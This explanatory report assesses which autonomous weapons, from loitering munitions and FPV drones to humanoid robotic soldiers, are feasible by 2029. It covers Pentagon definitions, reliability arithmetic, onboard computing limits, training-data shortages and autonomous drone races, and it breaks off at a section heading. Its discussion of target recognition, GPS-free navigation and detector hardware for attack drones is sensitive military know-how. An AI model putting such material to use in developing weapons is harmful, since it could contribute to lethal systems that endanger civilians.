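# Which Autonomous Weapons Are Feasible in the Near Term: From Narrow Drones to Robotic Soldiers

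## What autonomy, generality and battlefield capability mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used a few such weapons for decades, each built for one narrow job. A robotic soldier, meaning a general-purpose robot that can do most of an infantry soldier's tasks without a remote operator, does not exist. Many drones, munitions and ground vehicles fall between the two. People disagree about which of them are feasible, partly because they use "autonomous" to mean several things.

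Three machines show how widely these weapons vary. The Phalanx is a point-defence gun with a radar and a 20 mm rotary cannon on one mount. US warships have carried it since 1980 to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact. In automatic mode, its computer searches the sky, tracks what the radar finds, works out from speed and course whether the object threatens the ship, and fires if it does. An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft, often carrying an explosive charge, that a pilot flies through its onboard camera. Some have a guidance module, a small computer that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already marked, so that it can finish its dive after jamming cuts the radio link. The third is an armed humanoid such as the Phantom, a two-legged robot that the American start-up Foundation is developing for military work. It is still in trials.

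Of these, only the gun is clearly an autonomous weapon by the US military's definition, though most people would guess that it is the least autonomous and the humanoid the most.

### Who picks the target

That definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the 2023 version covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can override but which need no further input to fire. The 2012 version said "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human" but considered the definition otherwise intact.

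Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Once an operator has selected the target, the weapon can do much on its own, including steering itself all the way there. A human drives, flies or fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance, whatever the machine looks like. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) exempts mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. An ordinary FPV drone seems to fall into the last category.

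Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what selects the target, not on the machine's shape. The difference can be small. If jamming cuts the link to an FPV drone with a guidance module, the drone is semi-autonomous if it can only continue to the tank its pilot marked, but autonomous if its software may choose a different one. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not engage targets that no authorised person had selected if it lost its link.

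Autonomous weapons in this sense are not new. The Phalanx is an operator-supervised example, and the Israeli Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon too. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area until a target appears and then dives into it. It homes in on enemy radars, and could detect and attack them by itself from the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 essay in Just Security.

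The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. The 2023 text is still the latest publicly available, and it is unclear whether a newer edition exists.

The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is often mistaken for a ban or for a requirement to keep a "human in the loop", a phrase that had never appeared in Pentagon policy, as *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), pointed out before the 2023 revision. Three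 senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming equipment, as the Phalanx does, are exempt from that review. Since 2023, so are supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment and not people. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 change makes an armed robot dog easier to develop.

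The boundary with semi-autonomous weapons is unclear in two places. One is the term "specific target group". The directive's examples of such a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. The Just Security essay describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against such a formation twenty minutes after a scout has spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether drones that then hunt for single tanks across the area are still attacking targets that a human selected.

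Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend on what its owners let it do. The Altius, a drone sold by the American firm Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to engage. The absence of a weapon from an arsenal is therefore weak evidence that engineers cannot build it. Rules can also change quickly. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, states that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

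Official language sometimes conflates autonomous systems with unmanned ones, most of which are remotely operated today. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission statement of a planned US headquarters that is to lead "in autonomous warfare" by building "unmanned capabilities".

### Three properties of a machine

Autonomy is how much a machine does without a human, and for weapons the relevant tasks are selecting and engaging targets. Generality is the range of tasks, settings and targets a system can handle without redesign or retraining. Battlefield capability is the military effect a system achieves against an opponent who adapts to it. The directive's testing standard is similar to this last definition, since it requires weapons to function as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable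 countermeasures".

Engineers ran into the difference between the first two properties long ago, when they tried to put robots on a single scale from remote control to full autonomy. A thermostat needs no operator at all, and nobody wants to rank it above a Mars rover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, led a working group on the problem from 2003, and the result was a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It has three axes:

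- *Human independence* is higher the less a machine leans on people. Evaluators look at how often it needs input, how heavy the operator's workload is, and how many people one machine ties up.
- *Mission complexity* grows with the number of subtasks, the way they depend on each other, and the planning, perception and coordination they call for.
- *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, weather, obstacles, the number and movement of surrounding objects, and the state of communications.

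To score a machine, evaluators break its mission into small tasks, rate each task on every axis and combine the ratings into a level for the whole mission. Levels run from 0 (remote control) to 10 (the hardest missions in the hardest surroundings, with almost no human help). A level applies only to a particular mission and place, so a robot that scores well in a car park may score badly in a wood.

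Applied to six weapons, the axes give roughly the following picture. The ratings are judgements; real ALFUS scores would need measurement task by task.

| System | Category | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-defence gun (Phalanx) | Autonomous, operator-supervised | High once in automatic mode | Low: stop incoming missiles and aircraft | Low: open sky and sea |
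| Radar-hunting loitering munition (Harpy) | Autonomous | High after launch | Low: find a radar signal and dive on it | Low to medium: radars can go silent |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance (software for the last stretch) | Semi-autonomous | Low, then high for the final seconds | Low: stay on one marked target | High: trees, smoke, jamming, moving vehicles |
| Drone that searches an area for targets | Autonomous | High | Medium: navigate, search, recognise, choose, strike | High |
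| Remotely operated armed ground robot | Remotely operated | Low | Medium to high, with the operator doing the thinking | High: mud, rubble, wire, ditches |
| Robotic soldier (none exists) | Depends on who picks the targets | High | Very high | Very high |

The gun is near the top on independence from humans and near the bottom on the other two axes. It can operate independently with such limited abilities because its designers chose a simple environment for it. Hardly anything except a missile comes at a warship low, fast and straight across open water, so the gun has little to recognise and nothing to plan.

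The armed ground robot, by contrast, is versatile but has little autonomy. With different loads, ground robots can deliver ammunition, lay mines and evacuate the wounded, and with a gun mount they can also guard a position. All of this versatility depends on the person at the controls. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Without it, most of these machines are useless. Footage of such a robot holding a trench is therefore good evidence about its tracks, armour and radio, but shows almost nothing about its ability to make decisions.

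ALFUS does not measure how effective a machine is in combat. Bondar and Mande estimate that a single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, so an ordinary FPV drone would score poorly on human independence and mission complexity. Yet they also estimate that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Conversely, a robot might one day climb any staircase and open any door without help, and still be useless in battle because it is slow, loud and costs as much as a truck.

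A robotic soldier could be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, because its generality does not determine whether it or a human chooses the targets. One that found its own way through a village but needed a human's approval for every shot would be semi-autonomous, yet far more general than any autonomous weapon now in service.

When people confuse these properties, their disagreements are partly about words. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, as autonomous, and the Just Security essay accepts that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia the closest, but later in the same essay they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if they use different definitions of autonomy. The first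 requires a machine that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack for itself. Much of that is generality, and it is a much higher bar than the directive's test for autonomy, so a weapon can pass that test and still fall well short of end-to-end autonomy.

Generality also fits badly with how the Pentagon approves weapons. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. A point-defence gun can stay within its original approval for decades. A robotic soldier that selected its own targets would be valuable because it could handle missions and surroundings nobody had listed in advance, so it is hard to see how reviewers would set the limits of its approval.

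### What would count as feasible by 2029

"Near term" means the period to about 2029, roughly three years from the end of 2026. A manufacturer can plausibly turn a working prototype into a product and build it in quantity in that time, but three years is very short for a machine that does not yet work in the laboratory. US planners are working to similar dates. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, the new autonomous warfare headquarters is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, though it could open on time without the weapons it is supposed to command.

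"Feasible" needs the same care, since a weapon can be feasible in one sense and not in another. Four tests separate the senses:

1. Someone has demonstrated it, under conditions that outsiders know, including who chose the target and how many attempts failed.
2. It has worked in combat, against people trying to defeat it.
3. It is reliable enough to send unsupervised.
4. Manufacturers can produce it in numbers, at a price an army can pay. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by the estimate in CSIS, so a workshop run of fifty proves little.

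These tests are not successive stages. Armies at war readily use weapons that pass the second test and fail the third, because when a cheap drone misses, the crew can launch another.

The third test is the hardest to pass, and results on it are the easiest to overstate. The White House memorandum distinguishes reliability, which is performing as required "under given conditions", from robustness, which is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. An unsupervised weapon needs both. A wrong engagement, such as hitting an ambulance or its own side's trench, is a far more serious failure than hitting nothing, and a weapon with a good hit rate can still make too many of them. If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a wrong engagement, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is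 below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a wrong engagement, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

Oversight may be thin after systems are fielded. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all are weapons.

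Each kind of evidence is informative about only some of these tests. Engineering analysis can rule out a design, for instance because the battery, computer and warhead together weigh more than the airframe can lift, but it cannot show that the remaining designs will work. Controlled tests let experimenters count failures and trace their causes, but only under conditions the experimenters chose. Combat records are the only direct evidence of performance against an enemy who adapts. They are also the most selective, since units publish their hits and manufacturers repeat those reports, and a video of a strike seldom shows whether a person or a program picked the target. Field trials use real soldiers and terrain, but usually with the maker's engineers on hand and no enemy fire. Forecasts and production targets bear on the fourth test, and they deserve weight in proportion to how often the same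 forecasters have been right and the same factories have met their targets.

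## What a weapon must do on its own, and why generality is harder

To destroy a target without human help, a machine has to complete seven steps: navigate to the area, detect an object, classify it, decide whether it is a valid target, track it, strike it and assess the result. How hard each step is depends on the job. For example, a drone hunting military vehicles over open country faces different problems from a robotic soldier clearing a two-storey house, which means entering it, searching every room and dealing with whoever is inside.

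### One engagement, step by step

Navigation is easy for the drone when it has satellite positioning, because it only has to follow a list of coordinates, but jamming often blocks the signal. A common substitute is software that matches a camera's view of the ground to a stored map and corrects the route. The Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point uses this method for its final correction, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of experts and makers by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Map matching suits aircraft that fly high over ground that satellites have photographed well. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent reference images. The robot starts with no map of the inside of the house and has to build one while climbing stairs, opening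 doors and stepping over furniture without falling.

Detection means locating things in an image that may matter. From the air, a vehicle is a compact shape, though it may be only a few dozen pixels wide and half hidden by a tree. A robot searching a building has to find people behind beds and in dark cupboards, as well as weapons, tripwires and other exits. It also has to confirm that a room is empty, which is harder than finding something there because the robot has to search the whole room.

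The drone must then classify what it has found. It can carry a library of pictures of tanks, armoured vehicles and trucks. Its software compares the camera image with the library and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, dates from the 1970s and has always worked best on large, distinctive objects. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that fielded systems often recognised tanks by shape and height and usually recognised submarines by sound. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons in their survey with software for detecting people, and that software could establish only that a target was human. Neural networks have greatly improved recognition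 since then. But a fighter and a resident can look the same, so better recognition only partly helps the robot tell them apart.

The two jobs differ most in deciding whether a target is valid. An enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target, whatever it is doing. The drone still has to tell it from a friendly tank or a burnt-out wreck, but planners can settle much of this before launch by choosing an area where only enemy vehicles drive. That works only if the drone reaches that area. One of UNN's experts warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians, so he expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area.

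Nobody can decide in advance whom a weapon may attack inside a house. The person behind the door may be a fighter, a resident, a fighter who is surrendering or one too badly wounded to raise his hands. Telling them apart depends on behaviour and context, and the right answer may change within a second. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one weapon that could recognise surrender, Samsung's now-retired SGR-A1 sentry gun, which did so by detecting raised arms. They also noted that the vision software of 2017 could identify that a person was walking but not why. Newer models that combine images with language can describe a scene much better, but Steckler reports that their use on drones remains largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

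Tracking is the step engineers have come closest to solving for drones, and the guidance modules on some FPV drones already do it. Russia's Lancet loitering munition tracks targets with a Jetson TX2, a small Nvidia computer, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). A tracker described in *MaST* (2026) runs at 98 frames a second on the newer Jetson Orin Nano and scores 85.9 out of 100 for precision on a set of drone videos. Tracking is harder for a robotic soldier, which has to follow several people at once and remember the ones it can no longer see, such as a man who went upstairs two minutes ago.

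The drone's strike destroys it and ends its mission, so it does not have to assess the result. A second drone or a human can inspect the target. The robot has to shoot without hitting whoever is behind a thin wall, judge whether the person on the floor is dead, wounded or pretending, and then start again in the next room. If it judges wrongly, it may kill a prisoner or leave an armed enemy behind friendly soldiers.

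### Why air and open sea are easier than land

Beyond the complexity that the ALFUS framework measures, Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that a task is harder to program if its goal is vague, its success can't be measured numerically, or it involves other people or machines. A setting is harder if sensors can detect only part of it, if it is unmapped, or if someone in it is trying to defeat the machine. Flying to a grid reference and ramming a truck is easy in most of these respects, while clearing a house is hard in all of them.

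Air and open water have few obstacles, and reliable equations describe the physics of both. In principle, a list of waypoints and simple collision avoidance are enough for an aircraft or a boat to travel by itself for long periods. On land, the terrain varies, obstacles are of many kinds, and other vehicles and people behave unpredictably. The ground robots in the 2017 survey that could navigate alone mostly relied on maps made beforehand, which limited them to jobs such as patrolling a fence or carrying supplies over known ground.

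These advantages come from open space more than from flight itself. A drone at treetop height loses much of the benefit because it has to avoid branches and power lines. The sea has its own difficulties. A manager at Blue Water Autonomy, an American builder of uncrewed ships, told Steckler that such ships still cannot spot whales or pods of dolphins as well as people can, for lack of training data.

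Human experience is a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is far easier to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Armies don't teach recruits to open unfamiliar doors or walk over rubble, so it is easy to overlook these skills when estimating how much of a soldier's job a machine can do.

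### Why rare targets produce false alarms

A recogniser's reliability in the field depends on how common targets are, as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a recogniser finds 95 percent of targets and flags 1 percent of other objects as targets. The table shows its results when a drone carries it over two scenes.

| Scene | Objects | Targets | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
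|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside behind the front | 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | about 51% |
| Armoured column | 100 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | about 1% |

Both rows use the same recogniser. In the countryside, 990 objects are not targets, and the recogniser wrongly flags 1 percent of them, which is slightly more than the number of real targets it finds. If a fraction *b* of the objects are targets, and the recogniser finds a fraction *d* of the targets and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everything else, the false share of alarms is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]. To bring the false share in the countryside down to 1 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

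While the radio link works, a human checker can solve most of this problem by looking at the nineteen pictures and rejecting the ten tractors and vans, which takes a minute or so. Without the link, an autonomous drone would attack them. A commander can instead send autonomous drones only to places where most vehicles are enemy ones, which is one reason narrow weapons can be useful even with mediocre software. That option isn't available for a robot in an inhabited house, because most of the people it meets may be civilians.

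Real false-alarm rates also vary with the scene, whereas the example assumes 1 percent everywhere. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 review that found significantly more false detections when the weather worsened and the background became cluttered. Looking at the same object repeatedly has limited benefit, because software that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank in one frame will probably do so in the next.

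### Why long tasks need very high reliability

If a machine completes each step of a task with probability *p*, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99 percent per step, it completes 20 steps about 82 percent of the time. The chance falls below half at 69 steps and to about 13 percent at 200. To complete 200 steps nine times out of ten, the machine needs a success rate of about 99.95 percent per step, or one error in roughly 1,900 steps.

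There is no agreed way to count steps, but 20 is plausible for a drone's engagement, if one includes the small decisions inside each stage, and 200 for searching a house with a dozen doors. The drone's failures are also easier to make up for. At 82 percent each, two drones sent at the same target would hit it at least once about 97 percent of the time, if their failures were unrelated. An army cannot as easily send a second expensive robot into a house after the first has fallen on the stairs with half the rooms unsearched.

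Independence is a strong assumption, and recovery from errors greatly changes the result. If the machine detects and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes before they do harm, the effective error rate per step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). At 99 percent reliability per step, repairing half of all mistakes raises success over 200 steps from 13 to about 37 percent. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 82 percent, and reaching 90 percent requires repairing about 19 in 20. People succeed at long tasks mostly by correcting their mistakes, as when a soldier who tries the wrong door tries another. But some errors in combat, above all shooting the wrong person, cannot be repaired.

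Steps can also share a cause of failure. Suppose half of all missions take place in good conditions, where the machine succeeds at each step 99.9 percent of the time, and half in smoke and darkness, where it succeeds 98.1 percent of the time. The average is still 99 percent, but the machine now completes 200 steps in about 42 percent of missions. It completes 82 percent of missions in good conditions and only 2 percent of those in smoke and darkness. That is tolerable if the commander can tell beforehand which conditions the machine will face.

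The best measurements of how failure builds up over long tasks come from software agents, AI programs that work through a task by themselves on a computer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explained their results well. The chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, the half-life. The data came from METR, a group that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks agents completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

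Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot establish whether he is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, these runs suggest, if anything, that the failure rate rises during a task, but only under assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify. So the simple formula is a baseline, and it is unclear in which direction real agents depart from it. Robots might depart from it in a different way.

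*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In a separate example, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague in a simulated company's chat and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. A robot that wrongly recorded a room as empty could carry the mistake forward in the same way, since every later step would rely on it. The study's figures probably understate how well agents recover, because it covered only runs in which recovery had failed. An AI model also annotated the runs. The figures still show that agents need to notice a mistake before they can repair it. METR's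 evaluators saw agents struggle most in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information, and a house with armed people in it is very messy by that standard.

### What the machine can carry

If jamming can cut the link to a distant computer, the weapon has to do its computing onboard. Size, weight and power then limit the models it can run. According to Steckler, the best object detectors on such small hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

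A gap of this size arises because small drones can't carry the hardware that the most accurate detectors need, as Miller and Lohn (2023) show in *Onboard AI*. They compared YOLOv7 detectors on a standard test of everyday images. The largest model had a mean average precision of about 57 percent but needed a graphics processor that was too heavy and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest, with one twenty-fifth of the size and one sixtieth of the calculations, would fit but scored 38.7 percent. These scores are not the percentage of objects found, because they also reflect how many detections are right and how well the detector locates objects. Extra training on military images would raise both scores, but Miller and Lohn expected a gap to remain. They judged at the time that open-source detectors were not reliable enough for automatic targeting.

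Measurements from 2026 suggest that this limit makes a vehicle-hunting drone less accurate without ruling it out:

- On microcontrollers, the smallest and cheapest chips, *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) reports a choice between speed and accuracy. The fastest set-ups respond in 0.1 to 0.66 seconds but score only 7 to 17 percent, while the most accurate score 35 to 41 percent and take between 1.3 and nearly 13 seconds per image. Neither is much use on a fast drone.
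- A detector built for small objects in drone footage runs at 24.3 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano and draws 11.4 watts, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). Two lighter models on the same board reach 37 to 42 frames, with scores three to four points lower.
- On a more powerful Jetson limited to 10 watts, *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) measured 43.7 frames a second for a lightweight detector.

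Drones flying below 30 km/h usually need at least 20 frames a second, and attack drones fly much faster. At 100 km/h and 24 frames a second, a drone travels more than a metre between images. That is good enough for finding a truck but leaves little margin for avoiding a branch.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, are far slower. Steckler writes that drones running them take far longer to decide than a battlefield would permit. These models produce their output one word fragment at a time, and the processor has to read the whole model from memory for each fragment. A compact model of 3.5 gigabytes on a board that reads 70 gigabytes a second can produce at most 20 fragments a second, so a chain of reasoning 100 fragments long takes at least five seconds. A drone at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. A robot standing in a doorway opposite an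 armed man has much less than five seconds, yet it needs the reasoning most because it has to judge who is surrendering and who is not.

A larger machine can carry a larger computer, but its computing power is still limited. Miller and Lohn quote Tesla's former head of AI, who said that bigger networks made better predictions but that the company could not put them in its cars because of limits on computing. Tesla had designed its driving chip to use no more than 100 watts. A humanoid robot has a much smaller battery than a car and also needs it for walking.

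### Too little data, and the comparison with driverless cars

Recognition software learns from examples, and it often does worse in conditions that differ from them. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. A model trained on images of tanks in summer fields may miss one in snow, under netting or with a home-made cage welded to its turret. Miller and Lohn cite a test in which detectors' performance was 40 to 45 percent lower on images closer to everyday life than on other benchmarks. An enemy will also create such differences deliberately, with decoys and camouflage.

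The obvious remedy is more examples, but armed forces have few they can use. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that secrecy made the shortage worse, because governments often classified target data and could not share it with the researchers who needed it. A US Army project manager said in 2024 that the army's data was scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape", and Steckler reports that the US Navy keeps only a tiny share of what its warships record. The shortage is much worse for a robotic soldier, which would need examples of rooms, doors, rubble and frightened people, and a record of what a competent soldier did in each case and what happened next.

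Driverless cars show what it takes to make a machine work in a complicated setting on land. The latest dataset from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. The cars keep to roads the company has validated, carry bulky sensors and large batteries, and drive among people who mostly follow the rules and are not trying to destroy them. Even so, Waymo employs people in the United States and the Philippines to advise cars that get into difficulty. More data does not always help. When developers trained driving software on crashes, it learned to swerve so violently that it crashed more often.

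Some of the differences between a taxi and a weapon favour the weapon. A taxi company has to meet a safety standard that no army at war would apply to a cheap drone. Waymo's success is also a reason to be less pessimistic. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen named city centres as a setting that might be impossible to model completely, and Waymo's taxis now drive in them because the company mapped the streets, gathered data in the same places and kept remote helpers available. A vehicle-hunting drone can use some of these methods, since an army can photograph an area from above and collect images of the vehicles in it. A robot entering an enemy-held house for the first time can use almost none of them, and someone may shoot it if it stops to wait for advice.

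### Which limits are easing

Several of these limits are getting weaker. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones use Nvidia's Jetson boards, which improve with each generation; Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. Better chips may not let drones catch up with the laboratory, because the best models keep growing too, as Miller and Lohn warned. But a drone only needs a model good enough to recognise a truck, and each new board makes that easier. Steckler reports that benchmark scores have plateaued for the detectors usually fitted to drones, but this matters less for recognising a truck than for the work a robot must do.

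The war in Ukraine could also relieve the shortage of data. Both sides fly so many camera drones that they routinely film vehicles in mud, smoke and snow, and under various kinds of improvised camouflage. If units pool that footage and someone labels it, manufacturers can retrain their software on the conditions it will face. Some of the footage will be poor, because crews lower the resolution of their video links to avoid detection. Nearly all of it is shot from above, so it helps software recognize vehicles and trenches but hardly helps it recognize what is inside buildings, such as kitchens and stairwells.

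Simulation can supply examples that nobody has filmed, and it lets engineers run thousands of missions without losing a drone. It should work best where the physics is simple, so it should help more with flight than with walking over loose bricks or forcing a jammed door. It is weakest on human behaviour, since simulated civilians do only what the programmers thought of. Robot foundation models are large models trained on images, language and robot movements to control robots across many tasks. Their developers hope that this broad training will reduce the need for examples of each new situation.

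A major war would bring more money and talent to this work, but Steckler doubts that either would solve the most complex problems. He expects the pressure of war to push armies towards large numbers of cheaper, less capable systems. He also suggests that trials by the soldiers who will use them may be enough testing for cheap weapons with narrow abilities, while machines that carry out complex operations need much closer scrutiny.

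## Races, air-combat trials and recognition tests

Racing is a good way to measure how well a small drone flies by itself. The course stays the same, runs are timed, and some of the world's best pilots are willing to compete. However, racing tests only part of an attack drone's job. A racing drone has to navigate and track gates, but it never has to find an enemy vehicle or decide whether to attack it.

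### Drones against champion pilots

Swift, a quadcopter that flew against three leading human pilots in 2022, was the first autonomous drone to race at champion level. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a course of seven square gates in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high. The first drone to complete three laps won. The humans had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, a former Drone Racing League world champion, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's.

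Swift had some advantages that had little to do with skill. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots need about 220. It also had a sensor that measured the drone's acceleration, which a pilot in a headset cannot feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. Swift lost ten races: four after hitting the other drone, four after hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. It took no account of its opponent, so it flew just as fast when it was well ahead, whereas a human in the lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

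Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually adjusts to earn more. A small neural network received the simulated drone's estimated position and motion and issued commands for thrust and rotation. The network earned reward for approaching the next gate and keeping it in the camera's view.

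A network trained only in this way flies badly in reality because the simulator simulates slightly inaccurately how the motors and the air move the drone, and how far the drone's estimate of its position will be from its true position. To correct both errors, the researchers flew the drone round the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. They added the typical errors they measured to the simulator and trained the network further. In the races, Swift relied on its onboard sensors and a map of the track. The corrections were specific to that drone and track, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed.

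Few places have external cameras to measure a drone's errors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Delft University of Technology competed without them in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and banned all external aids. During training, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's motor strength, drag and other properties, often by 40 or 50 percent, so the network had to learn to fly any drone in that range. The real drone's behaviour mostly fell inside it. The finished network has only three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It runs on the drone's flight-control chip and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The vision software needed a larger computer, a Jetson Orin NX.

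The Delft drone completed two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds at best, reached about 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a row. The victory was less clear-cut than it sounds, because the organisers' results give no finishing time for any of the three humans in the heats they lost to it, or for the drone in the final. Its semi-final time of 16.59 seconds was still about two and a half seconds faster than the best human time in the knockout. At least two of the other autonomous entrants failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to humans.

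It was also far from reliable. The team's most dependable network completed 88 percent of 43 flights, each lasting less than half a minute, although Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or development problems. The faster network that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model the vision errors that sometimes caused them. Weapons developers could likewise find that a simulator accurately predicts a drone's speed but not how often it will fail.

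Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, call the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and human players have not caught up with such programs since. In drone racing, however, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone five races to four at the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026.

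That drone belonged to the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, and was the fastest autonomous entrant. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) gives its best lap as 12.032 seconds, against 12.832 for the Delft team. According to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, it clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher from the institute told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the camera and that another drone flying close by can disturb the sensors. The institute published the article and had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. Its earlier paper, *On Your Own* (2025), also records a human win, by 5.04 seconds to 5.60.

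Autonomous drones do worse when they have to fly near other drones. In a four-drone race at the 2026 championship, two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished. In a similar race the year before, the Delft drone flew into a slower competitor because it had no software for detecting other drones. Developers would have to solve this problem before sending a fast swarm through a wood.

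### When nobody knows where the gates are

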